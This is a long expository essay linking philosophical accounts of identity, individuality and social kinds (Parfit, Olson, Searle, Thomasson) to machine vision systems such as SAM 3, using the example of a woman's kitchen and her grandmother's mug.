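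On the biological account, which Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997), each of us is an organism and exists for as long as that organism is alive. Olson points out that there is a human animal wherever there is a human person, and that the animal seems to think. If the woman is not that animal, two beings are thinking her thoughts. The main difficulty for Olson is that many people believe they would go wherever their brain went. If surgeons moved the woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought, into another body, Olson would say she had stayed behind and lost an organ.

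Parfit's test case is fission. A man's body is dying, so surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different brother's body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, just as the repaired ship and the rebuilt one can't both be the ship of Theseus. Choosing one patient would be arbitrary. If he is neither, he has ceased to exist, although he would have survived if just one transplant had worked.

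A defender of the psychological account can add a rule that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. Whether a patient is the original man then depends on what happened in another operating theatre. Parfit accepts that the man is neither patient, but argues that this hardly matters, because his relation to each of them contains everything worth caring about in survival. Olson's biological account avoids this puzzle because half a brain is an organ, not an organism. But an early embryo can split into identical twins, so biological accounts must also deal with branching.

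### What cameras use instead

Person re-identification is the task of finding the same person in footage from different cameras or times. A network typically turns each picture of a person into a vector and looks for the most similar vectors among earlier pictures. Faces, clothing and gait (the way someone walks) all help.

Clothing helps identify a person within one afternoon but is misleading the next day. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) describes three ways researchers deal with this. Some train the network to separate clothing from the rest of its description of a person. Others rely on traits that change less than clothes, or fit a three-dimensional model of the body's shape. These methods often need sharp pictures from a limited range of angles, and they may fail when the footage is blurred or the person is far away. *GaitFace* (2026) is a dataset that combines faces with gait for identifying people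 at long range.

A person's face, clothes and gait are evidence about which body is in view. Neither Locke nor Olson would say that having a certain face makes someone the same person. The next table compares their two accounts with a face-matching system.

| What happens to the woman | Psychological account | Biological account | Face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| She changes her coat | Same person | Same person | Match |
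| Her cerebrum moves to another body | She goes with it | She stays behind | Matches the body left behind |
| She enters an irreversible coma | She is gone | She is still there | Match |
| She dies, and her body is intact | She is gone | She is gone | May still match |

Only the case in the first row is common, so re-identification can work without a theory of persons. It also helps that people, unlike inanimate objects, can say who they are.

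### Individuals as patterns that predict themselves

Some researchers have tried to find individuals by how they behave over time instead of how they look. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) want a method that would work on another planet, where we could not assume that living things have skins or cell membranes. They propose that an individual carries information from its past into its future.

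If Sₙ is the state of a system now and Sₙ₊₁ is its next state, its organismal individuality is

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

H measures uncertainty in bits, so A* is the amount by which knowing the present reduces uncertainty about what comes next. Suppose we record only whether the woman is busy or resting. The two states are equally common, and she stays in the same state from one minute to the next 90% of the time. If we don't know her present state, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about her state in the next minute. Knowing her present state reduces that to about 0.47 bits, so A* is about 0.53 bits.

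Suppose we add a mug that never moves and is equally likely to be on either of two shelves. Its own A* is 1 bit. If the mug's position is independent of what the woman does, the woman and the mug together score 1.53, so the measure favours treating them as one system.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of individuality never fall as a system grows, so the measures can't locate exact boundaries without a penalty for size. A flat penalty would not help here. The mug adds 1 bit and the woman only 0.53, so any penalty large enough to exclude the mug would exclude her too. A* measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, including the addition, so the mug can raise A* without helping to predict the woman. In an earlier version of the paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggested that adding a second individual's limbs would be unlikely to improve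 predictions of the first. That is plausible, but A* could still rise for the same reason.

The search is also large. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and its environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

Krakauer and colleagues have another measure, colonial individuality, for systems that depend heavily on their surroundings:

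A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

where Eₙ is the state of the environment. Suppose a system switches on whenever its present state differs from that of a randomly changing environment, and off otherwise. Its own state predicts nothing, so A* is 0, but its state and the environment's together predict everything, so A is 1 bit. The same system can therefore be a perfect individual by one measure and no individual at all by the other.

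Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studies patterns on a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Two identical patterns can't be told apart by their contents, so the paper distinguishes them by the fact that disturbing one changes its own future and need not affect the other's. The theory also allows individuals to split. Under one simple rule, a square pattern with sides of q cells becomes four separate individuals within q steps. The method produces a family tree, much as Parfit recommends for fission, without having to choose one of the four as the original.

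### Markov blankets

A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables in a model. Once we know their values, nothing else in the model helps to predict that variable. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a burglar alarm that responds to movement and to power surges. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus.

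The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to find the boundaries of living things. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles interact in a fluid, chose the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and computed their blanket. The blanket particles formed a layer around the inside, rather like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this treats a feature of the model as a feature of the system being modelled, as if the contour lines on a map were part of the mountain. Friston counted only electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the mechanical forces in the same simulation. A different threshold for what counts as an influence would also have changed which particles were connected. Because the forces worked only at short range, the blanket unsurprisingly surrounded the inside.

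The Markov blanket of John's call depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the alarm, the blanket grows from two variables to four (movement, power surges, John's tinnitus and Gloria's call), although nothing in the house has changed.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* drew 35 published commentaries. One of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), replies that there is a continuum between using blankets as a tool and taking them to be real boundaries. Another, *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic than the original paper and argues that neither use can settle where the mind ends. Some supporters welcome a movable boundary. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes that the mind's blanket sometimes extends to things in a person's surroundings,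 which might include a prosthetic leg.

A defender could also say that every scientific description depends on a choice of variables, and that this dependence is harmless if sensible choices give similar results. They probably would for the woman at the counter, since most of what affects her insides passes through her skin, senses, mouth or lungs. But during pregnancy, a modeller who asks what shields the woman's heart from the room will draw a different boundary from one who asks what shields the fetus's heart from the woman's.

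### Boundaries that someone can open

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* adds decisions to the blanket. It defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside from everything else. The boundary has a passive part, through which the world affects the system, and an active part, through which the system affects the world. The inside and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

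To measure how well the boundary holds, let V be the inside, A the active part, P the passive part and E the environment, with a prime for the next moment. Infiltration is

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

averaged or otherwise combined over time. It is zero if the environment affects the inside and the actions only through the passive part. When the woman sees a knife, the light reaches her through her eyes and adds no infiltration. When the knife cuts her, it does.

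A surgeon who operates on the woman also cuts her. Critch addresses such cases with the example of two single-celled creatures that open up to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses a boundary but does not violate it, because each creature's own decision process led it to open. Similarly, an operation the woman has agreed to respects her boundary. This idea gives less guidance for a patient in a coma, who can't make a decision for a surgeon to respect. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems generally, but presents this as speculation.

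### Agents that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for decision-makers directly. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

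0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse time to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent. A thermostat would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

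Under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind provably recover the correct decisions and goals. The test reliably picks out humans, because people usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed. It would also pick out a firm that adjusts its prices, and it would miss a patient who feels pain but cannot act.

Counting agents is harder, because the method groups decisions by the goals they serve. When a human and a robot share one goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Conjoined twins who wanted the same thing would presumably count as one agent too. Kenton and colleagues point out that the result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the experimenter records where the mouse goes but leaves out the cheese, the method identifies position itself as the mouse's goal.

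### Which of these should a machine protect?

For the woman making tea, these methods mostly agree. The region that SAM 3 outlines contains one organism and one subject, her face matches yesterday's pictures, and she changes what she does when circumstances change. If a machine mistakes her for her sister, a clearer picture or a question will usually correct the mistake. The methods could support an instruction such as "don't hurt anyone in the kitchen" without anyone choosing between Parfit and Olson.

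That choice can matter in a hospital. Suppose the woman is in an irreversible coma and her doctors know exactly which parts of her brain still work. A machine with the same information could predict how long a ventilator would keep her organism alive, but not whether switching it off would end her life or only stop the bodily processes that had once supported it. Even if everyone agreed that she was still there, they would have to decide whether a life without any experience was worth prolonging. Any written instructions she left would be evidence of what she wanted, but how much weight they should have now is another ethical question.

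## Does learning from language give machines the human list of objects?

SAM 3 can outline the woman at the counter because someone gives it the word "person". A model that learns from words has an advantage over one that groups similar patches or relies on motion, since people have already named most of the things they talk about. Open-vocabulary segmentation uses these names to find the pixels of whatever a word or phrase refers to, without a fixed list of categories.

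### From a phrase to a set of masks

SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a separate mask for every match in an image or in a video of up to 30 seconds. Earlier systems usually needed two models to do this, one to draw a box around whatever matched the phrase and another to turn the box into a mask.

The model encodes the picture and the phrase, then combines them so that the picture's features depend on the phrase. 200 learned vectors, called object queries, then search these features. Query i outputs one mask and the probability dᵢ that the mask matches the phrase. The queries resemble slots, but the model learns from labelled examples what they should find.

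Recognising an object often depends on the rest of the picture, which a query that concentrates on one region may miss. The model therefore has a presence token, a further vector that estimates the probability p that the phrase applies to anything in the image. The final score of each mask is

sᵢ = dᵢ × p

and the model keeps masks that score at least 0.5. Suppose the user types "mug" and p is 0.98. If the queries for the two mugs give 0.95 and 0.94, the final scores are 0.93 and 0.92, and both masks stay. If the user types "teapot" and p is 0.05, the kettle drops out even if its own query gives 0.80, because the product is only 0.04.

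In a video, a tracker follows each mask using the memory and overlap rule described earlier. Every 16 frames, it can replace its mask with the detector's if both masks have high confidence scores and overlap by at least 80%. Meta's announcement of an updated version, *SAM 3.1* (2026), explains why detecting and tracking conflict. To detect mugs, a model needs features that are similar for all mugs, but to track one mug, it needs features that distinguish that mug from the others. Learning the word "mug" therefore doesn't help a model tell the grandmother's mug from the copy, and may make it harder.

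### How people's categories get in

People's categories enter at nearly every step of producing the training data for *SAM 3*. A language model writes a caption for a picture, and a second program extracts noun phrases from it. The current version of SAM 3 proposes masks for each phrase. One checker accepts or rejects each mask, and another decides whether the masks cover every instance. If any instance is missing, a person corrects the masks.

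At first, people did all the checking. Meta's researchers then used these people's decisions to train versions of Llama 3.2, the company's language model, as checkers. On the quality of masks, the trained checkers agreed with the majority of human annotators 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a single annotator. On completeness, the trained checkers agreed 81% of the time and a single annotator 82%. The process produced 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases, plus another 1.4 billion masks that only machines had checked.

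Captions mostly mention common things, so the researchers also built an ontology of 22.4 million entries from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. They chose broad entries by hand, such as "human" and "mammals", and included everything below them. The ontology helped them find pictures of rarer things. It also supplied wrong phrases for training. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the model might be trained to reject "tabby cat", "dog" and "Chihuahua". In one experiment, training with 30 wrong phrases per image instead of none raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones from 0.44 to 0.68.

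The ontology reflects what people have recorded in a database, which is not the same as what they value. About half the entries are humans and 3.1 million are artworks, but only about 1,600 are kitchenware. Well-known people and paintings, such as the *Mona Lisa*, have their own entries in Wikidata, but the grandmother's mug can only be an unnamed example of a mug.

Cleaning the phrases has a similar effect. A program removes possessives before anyone draws masks, so "grandmother's mug" would presumably become "mug". This is sensible, since a checker can't see from a photograph whose mug it is, but people usually use possessives to refer to the particular things they care about.

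Annotators rejected phrases that don't pick out a set of objects, such as "it" and "blue", and vague ones such as "sunlight". For videos, the researchers also filtered out words for whole scenes, such as "room", and for things in the background, because they wanted examples of moving objects. They trained the model to return nothing for judgments about people, such as "a smart person".

### Agreement with people, and among people

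The main test for SAM 3 has about 169,000 image-phrase pairs, and in most of them the phrase doesn't apply to the image. The recognition score is the correlation between the model's answers about whether the phrase applies and the correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The mask score combines precision and recall, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The combined score is the recognition score multiplied by the mask score.

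| System | Recognition | Masks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, the best earlier model | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| SAM 3 with a trained checker | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

SAM 3 more than doubled the earlier score and reached about three quarters of the human score. It also gave the right number for 93.8% of the pictures in CountBench, a test of counting.

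SAM 3.1, the March 2026 update, processes up to 16 objects together. It is twice as fast as SAM 3 on videos with a moderate number of objects and about as accurate. Vision Banana, an image generator that can also segment pictures, comes closest to SAM 3 on the combined score. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports that Vision Banana has the best mask score on this test, but its combined score is 47.5, according to *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which is lower than SAM 3's.

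People score only 72.8 partly because they disagree about what the phrases mean. One annotator might include the frame in "mirror" while another leaves it out. They can also differ over whether a "person" includes the backpack she is wearing, or whether a person in a painting counts. Some disagreed about how many houses a picture showed, or whether a certain car was a Jeep.

Suppose a mirror's glass fills 8,000 pixels and its frame 2,000. If one annotator marks only the glass and another marks both, their masks overlap by 8,000/10,000, or 0.8. That passes seven of the ten standards, so the second annotator would score 0.7 when judged against the first, although neither made a mistake.

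To allow for this, three people annotated each matching phrase in the test, and a model's answer is scored against the annotation it fits best. The human score also uses the two annotators who agree most on each picture. On the phrases with three annotations, these best pairs scored 76.2, while pairs chosen at random scored 55.5. Much of the apparent agreement between people therefore depends on accepting several answers.

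If annotators disagree about whether a "mirror" includes its frame, their conflicting annotations would teach a model to offer both answers with 50% confidence each, so a user who typed "mirror" might get two overlapping masks. SAM 3 instead learns two ways of scoring its masks. For each example, training updates only the one with the smaller error, so each can specialise in one interpretation. A separate classifier then predicts which to use. This reduced overlapping masks by 15%. But the classifier learns from annotators' choices, and a user who wants to protect an antique frame may mean something different by "mirror" than they did.

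### Does the model know what the words mean?

The presence token can make the model depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, gave SAM 3 photographs that all contained glass or other transparent objects. The model found something in 93% of them when the prompt was "glass", but in only 1% when it was "see-through object". Another part of the model, which marks matching pixels before the presence score applies, located the glass almost equally well with either phrase (overlaps of 0.88 and 0.84).

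The same thing happened with "camouflaged object". SAM 3 accepted that prompt for only 2% of the photographs in one set, though every photograph contained a camouflaged object. When Wu and colleagues set p to 1, the overlap with the correct region rose from 0.01 to 0.47. SAM 3.1 had much the same problem. Wu and colleagues also trained an extension of SAM 3 that answers such prompts, so the limitation isn't permanent. But someone who wants a machine to move everything breakable off the counter may do better typing "mug", "plate" and "glass" than "breakable object".

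A more serious test is whether the model can reject a word that fits an object's appearance but not the object itself. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change the main object's surface pattern, surroundings or material in photographs while keeping its outline. People reviewed about 48,000 altered pictures and kept 2,146. Each picture came with a correct phrase and a misleading one. The table shows the percentage of misleading phrases the model accepted, with and without GPT-5.5 checking its answers.

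| What changed | Example | Misleading phrase | SAM 3 | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | a suitcase with a giraffe's markings | "giraffe" | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Surroundings | a teddy bear in the snow | "polar bear" | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Material | a dove made of crystal | "living dove" | 66.3 | 29.2 |
| All pictures | | | 21.2 | 13.5 |

Patterns and surroundings rarely caused errors in SAM 3, but it accepted the misleading phrase for two thirds of the objects whose material had changed. In 38% of these pictures, it also failed to find the object when given the correct description, such as "amethyst crystal". GPT-5.5 reduced errors over material by more than half but increased errors over surroundings.

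The test may make SAM 3 look worse at nouns than it is. People call a crystal dove "a dove", and captions probably do too, so the misleading phrases depend on adjectives such as "living" and "real". SAM 3 may have learned correctly how people label pictures. The error would still matter to a dove's owner, because a machine could go on reporting a living dove after someone had replaced it with an ornament. Liang and colleagues also altered only one object in each picture, so their results don't show how the model would do with a real dove and a crystal one side by side.

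### Whose words are they?

Meta's annotators worked in the Asia-Pacific region and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and all were proficient in English. Meta's researchers acknowledge that the annotators don't represent everyone who will use SAM 3. The meaning of a word can vary between regions, as the researchers also acknowledge, and it can vary more between languages.

English grammar separates objects from substances, as in "a cup" but "some sand". Japanese nouns don't make this distinction, and Japanese speakers count with extra words, much as English speakers count "sheets" of paper. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) tested whether this difference in grammar affects what people take a new word to mean. They showed something to children and adults in the United States and Japan, gave it an invented name, and asked which of two other things had the same name. One matched the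 original in shape but not material, and the other matched it in material but not shape.

For a complicated object, such as a lemon squeezer, both English and Japanese speakers chose by shape. For a simple solid, such as a cork pyramid, English speakers tended to choose another pyramid, while Japanese speakers were more likely to choose pieces of cork. This difference already appeared among two-year-olds. Language therefore mattered most when a thing could be seen as either an object or a lump of material.

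Peggy Li, Yarrow Dunham and Susan Carey (2009) doubted that this shows a difference in how people see objects. They found the same effect in several experiments that asked about a new word, including for Mandarin speakers, but it disappeared in an experiment that didn't involve interpreting a noun. They concluded that English speakers expect a new noun to name a countable object because so many English nouns do. The effect could still apply to a model like SAM 3, whose task is to interpret nouns. A model that learned from Japanese phrases might respond differently to a new word for a cork pyramid than one that learned from English phrases, even if Japanese and English speakers see the pyramid the same way.

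Languages also group familiar objects differently. Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers. Grouped by their most common names, the containers fell into seven categories in English, 15 in Spanish and five in Chinese. One Chinese word covered 40 of them, while no English word covered more than 19. But speakers of the three languages agreed much more closely when they sorted the containers by similarity.

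These differences affect how many containers a model should return for a given word, and which ones, but not where one container ends and the next begins. If someone asks a machine to save the jars in a flooded kitchen and the request is translated, the machine could easily rescue some of the bottles too.

### Individuation before words

Infants divide up some scenes long before they can name anything in them, as the experiment with the partly hidden rod showed. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second doll behind the screen. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two, which suggests they had expected two.

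Early word learning seems to build on such divisions. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (1991) taught invented words to two-year-olds who were learning English. The children applied a word for a solid object to things of the same shape, and a word for a substance to more of the same material. They did this whether or not they had begun to use the grammar that distinguishes "a cup" from "some sand".

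Words may still help infants to count things by kind. Xu and Carey (1996) showed infants a toy truck and a toy duck coming out from behind a screen one at a time. Twelve-month-olds expected to find two toys there, but ten-month-olds generally did not. Xu (2002) later found that nine-month-olds did expect two objects if they heard a different word for each. But words can't be necessary for this, because great apes can do something similar. Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008) hid one kind of food, secretly replaced it with another, and found that apes kept searching for the first.

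A machine could therefore learn many of the object boundaries that people use without learning from language, as models that learn from motion already suggest. Language adds the kinds that people sort those objects into, which is a large addition because the kind often determines the count. Frege's pack of cards should get one mask if the prompt is "deck" and 52 if it is "card". When prompted with "mug", SAM 3 returns each mug in the kitchen separately, whereas a slot-based model might merge them.

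### What a noun leaves out

A noun may stop applying to something that still exists. A kitten becomes a cat, and a passenger who leaves the train is no longer a passenger, but the animal and the person still exist. Other nouns, such as "mug", stop applying at about the time the object ceases to exist. If the grandmother's mug breaks into 20 pieces, most people would say the mug is gone. SAM 3 doesn't learn the difference between these two kinds of noun, because it learns only which pixels match a phrase in a picture or a short clip. Its training examples don't label a kitten and the cat it becomes as the same object or as different ones.

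A noun also doesn't specify which of several things of the same kind is meant. SAM 3 has separate controls for finding a kind of object and selecting an individual one. If the user draws a box around one dog as an example, the model looks for every dog. To select only that dog, the user must switch to another mode and click on it, and the tracker then follows it. The woman could select her grandmother's mug this way, but the tracker could still mix up the two mugs later.

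But language contains much more than nouns. The woman could explain that her grandmother made the mug on the left, and a language model could use SAM 3 to find it. Meta's researchers combined the two in a system that can answer questions such as which object in a picture someone uses to guide a horse. A language model could also have read that a mug survives being chipped but not being smashed, and that people often treasure things their relatives made. This would help it guess why she keeps the mug on the left at the back of the cupboard and lets guests use the other one. It could not be sure without asking her, since she might just prefer drinking from the copy.

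## Which valued things cannot be found by looking?

The woman could explain why she keeps her grandmother's mug at the back of the cupboard, and her explanation would largely settle how much it matters. The value of the banknote on the counter depends on other people. She can buy groceries with it only as long as shopkeepers accept it, and nothing in the note itself makes them do so. A model such as SAM 3 could outline the note perfectly, but the outline would not show whether the note is still money.

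### How paper becomes money

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle contrasts a pocket knife with a twenty-euro note. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, but the note can pay for something only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls this kind of function a status function and explains it with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For the note, X is a printed piece of paper, Y is money, and C is a country that uses the euro.

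People can apply the formula to its own results. Making certain noises, which are all that a microphone at a wedding records, counts as uttering a sentence. Uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, some promises count as contracts, and entering a certain kind of contract counts as getting married.

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced that the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight, although the paper itself would not change. These notes made up 86% of the currency in circulation (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020, *Cash and the Economy*). The government wanted to stop counterfeiting and make hoards of untaxed cash useless.

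The old notes looked the same after midnight, but people could no longer spend them in most shops. The Reserve Bank of India's *Withdrawal of Legal Tender Status for ₹ 500 and ₹ 1000 Notes* (2016) still let people deposit them at a bank or exchange a small number for cash. The Reserve Bank's *Instructions to Authorised Persons* (2016) kept the notes legal tender for three more days for a few purposes, such as exchanges at international airports. The table shows what someone could do with an old 500-rupee note in the days after the announcement.

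| Place | What the note could do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shop | Nothing, by law |
| Bank, paying into an account | Add 500 rupees to the balance |
| Bank counter, with proof of identity | Become valid cash, up to 4,000 rupees |
| International airport | Become valid cash, up to 5,000 rupees |
| Railway ticket office | Pay for a ticket |

In Searle's terms, X is the same in every row, while Y varies with C. The note's worth also depended on who held it. Customers who had not completed their bank's identity checks could deposit at most 50,000 rupees, so a large pile of notes could be worth less to them than to customers who had.

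About 99% of the old notes eventually went back to the Reserve Bank, so people still valued them as something to deposit. But a deposit was less useful than cash. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the cash shortage lowered economic growth by at least 2 percentage points in that quarter, even though the total of cash and bank deposits stayed about the same. A machine looking after a family's savings could have kept every note clean and dry but missed the deadline for depositing them.

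### When people are wrong about what counts

The philosopher Barry Smith objected to Searle that something can count as Y without being Y (Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*). If a forger floods Albania with fake dollars, the notes may count as dollars there until someone takes one to an American bank. The Berlin Wall counted as the border of West Berlin in almost every context, but the legal border was some metres away, so a model that outlined the wall would have put the border in the wrong place. Smith also imagines a murderer who counts as the owner of a house without being its owner, because he has buried the homeowner under the cellar floor, altered the property records and convinced everyone that the house is his.

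Searle replied that these cases still depend on what people accept. A forged dollar isn't real, even if a shopkeeper mistakes it for one that is, because it doesn't meet the criteria people accept for being a dollar. He denied that who owns a painting could be a fact totally independent of human observers. But he and Smith agree that people can be mistaken in a particular case. A machine that learned only how people treat a thing now would copy their mistakes, so it also needs to learn the criteria people would use to correct them.

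### Nothing to outline

The wall and the forged dollars are physical things, but Smith's harder examples have no physical form. In his 1995 book, Searle claimed that money always needs some physical form, even if only a blip on a computer disk. Smith answered that the blip is a record of the money and can't itself buy anything. Searle conceded that he had been wrong, and that credit cards and traces on disks only represent money. He also said that a company doesn't need a physical form. It may own buildings and employ people, but it isn't made of them.

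Debts are similar. If the woman's brother promises on Tuesday to pay her fifty pounds, the sound is gone within seconds, but he still owes her the money on Wednesday. If he also signed a note, burning it would not cancel the debt. Smith argues that ownership can exist even without a record. He imagines a painting found in a family's cellar ninety years after they acquired it. If an investigation shows that the family rightfully owns the painting, then they also owned it throughout the years when no document recorded their ownership.

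Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, states the difference between banknotes and companies as two principles. For a physical thing x and an institutional kind K, such as money:

x is a K if and only if there are conditions C such that people collectively accept that whatever meets C is a K, and x meets C.

For abstract things, such as companies and laws:

A thing of kind K exists if and only if certain conditions hold and people collectively accept that a K exists whenever those conditions hold.

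A banknote is a physical object that itself meets the conditions for being money, so a camera can photograph it. The principle for companies doesn't require any physical object to count as the company. Suppose a woman runs a pottery company from her house. A camera could find the kiln, the stock and the woman, but the company could survive if she sold the kiln, replaced the stock and hired someone else to run it. An official could also end the company by striking it off the register, even if the kiln, the stock and the woman were all still there.

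Thomasson concludes from these principles that a community can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for something to be its money, because accepting them makes them sufficient. Outsiders can be wrong about these conditions and have to discover them, as they would discover facts about nature. A machine that studies people is in the same position.

Smit, Buekens and du Plessis argue in *What is Money?* that actions and incentives fully explain money, borders and property, so talk of status is unnecessary. On this view, a shopkeeper takes a banknote because she expects her suppliers to take it from her. If they are right, a machine could learn what money is by watching people trade, without a separate concept of status. It would still need to watch the people, because a banknote looks the same whether or not anyone accepts it.

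### The facts and the rule behind them

An outsider can be wrong about a banknote by misjudging the note itself or by having the wrong rule about which notes are money. Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, explains the difference using the trial of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander accused of ordering the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Mladić's lawyers might dispute what he did by arguing that he never gave the order, or dispute the conditions for being a war criminal by arguing that giving such an order is not a war crime.

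Epstein says that facts about what Mladić did ground the fact that he is a war criminal. Other facts set up, or "anchor", the conditions for being a war criminal. These include treaties, court decisions, customs and official practices. For a dollar bill, the grounds include the fact that the right institution issued it, and the anchors are whatever makes that the test. *Collective Attitudes and the Anthropocentric View* follows Epstein in doubting that people's attitudes alone could anchor the rules. If that doubt is right, a machine could not learn all the rules by asking people what they believe.

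The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects that anchoring is just a kind of grounding. Epstein replies that we can sensibly ask whether someone would be a war criminal in a world that had never had a Geneva Convention. If the same atrocities would be enough to make someone a war criminal there, the convention can't be among the grounds. Schaffer accepts the example but suggests, among other explanations, that treaties and customs help fix what "war criminal" means and don't help make anyone a war criminal.

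Engineers can use the distinction without settling that dispute, because the two mistakes need different remedies. A machine that accepts a forged note should inspect the paper more closely, while one that accepted a genuine 500-rupee note in a shop on 9 November 2016 needed information about the government's withdrawal of those notes. It is less clear whether the withdrawal changed the rule for legal tender or was a new fact under a rule that had always excluded withdrawn notes, but in either case the information was not on the note.

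### Made for one thing and used for another

Most household objects don't need collective acceptance. A mug would hold tea even if nobody agreed that it was a mug. But whether it is a mug may still depend on what its maker meant it to be, which nobody can see by looking at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that someone made intentionally for a purpose. By this definition, a doorstop that a mason carved is an artifact, but a stone that rolled down a hill is not, even if the two look exactly alike and both are holding doors open.

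In Thomasson's account, as Koslicki summarises it, an artifact of kind K is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K, and the maker's idea of what Ks are must largely match that of earlier makers. Thomasson points out that if we defined each kind of artifact by what it can do, a broken screwdriver would not be a screwdriver, and a metal snow coaster shaped like a wok would be a wok. Defining artifacts by their intended function is better, but works of art may have no function, and someone can make a chair that they never want anyone to sit on.

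The psychologist Paul Bloom holds a similar view of how people classify things. *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) describes his argument that neither looks nor use can define a clock. Clocks come in too many shapes, a broken clock is still a clock, and a tree's shadow can tell the time without being a clock. For Bloom, a thing is a clock because someone made it to be one, and its looks and use are only evidence of that intention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagrees. He sees the inventor as just another user, and thinks later users can decide that an object is something else.

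Barrett and colleagues told people stories about objects whose use had changed and asked what the objects were. In one story, a man makes something out of string to catch fish. The river carries it away, and another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and always uses it for resting. Participants judged whether it was a fishing net or a hammock. They were 24 Shuar adults, from villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and 108 British students. The Shuar chose the maker's category 73.6% of the time and the students 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answers changed little depending on whether the new use belonged to one person or to a whole community.

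These majorities are too small to show that everyone classifies by the maker's intention. Nearly half of the students chose the original category in half of their stories or fewer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some people may classify by current use instead, and that forcing a choice between two names could exaggerate a weak preference.

Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, found that the answer also depends on which question people are asked. They showed adults and children drawings of four unfamiliar objects and told them how each was made and used. For example, Jack had made one object for catching goldfish, but Sally, or in some versions everyone, now used it for carrying bottles. They asked some participants what the object was really for, and others whether it was really a fish catcher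 or a bottle carrier. The table gives the average number of answers, out of four, that matched the maker's intention, where guessing would give 2.

| Age group | What is it for? One user | What is it for? Everyone | What is it? One user | What is it? Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

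Adults followed the maker's intention throughout. Children did so only when they were naming the object and just one person used it differently. But even three-year-olds can take a maker's intention into account. They usually give the same name to things of the same shape. Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003), in *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, found that this tendency disappeared when someone explained why two objects meant to be different kinds of thing had the same shape.

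Defeyter and colleagues also swapped the uses between participants, so the same drawing could represent a fish catcher for one adult and a bottle carrier for another. The adults' answers depended on a story about the object's past, so no model given only the drawing could have matched both groups' answers.

A household machine need not always classify objects by their maker's intention. If the woman has propped her back door open with a garden stone, a robot that recognised only purpose-made doorstops might tidy the stone away. She wants the door to stay open, so Dennett's view is the better guide here. The maker matters more for her grandmother's mug, which would still be that mug if someone kept pencils in it.

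### What an image leaves out

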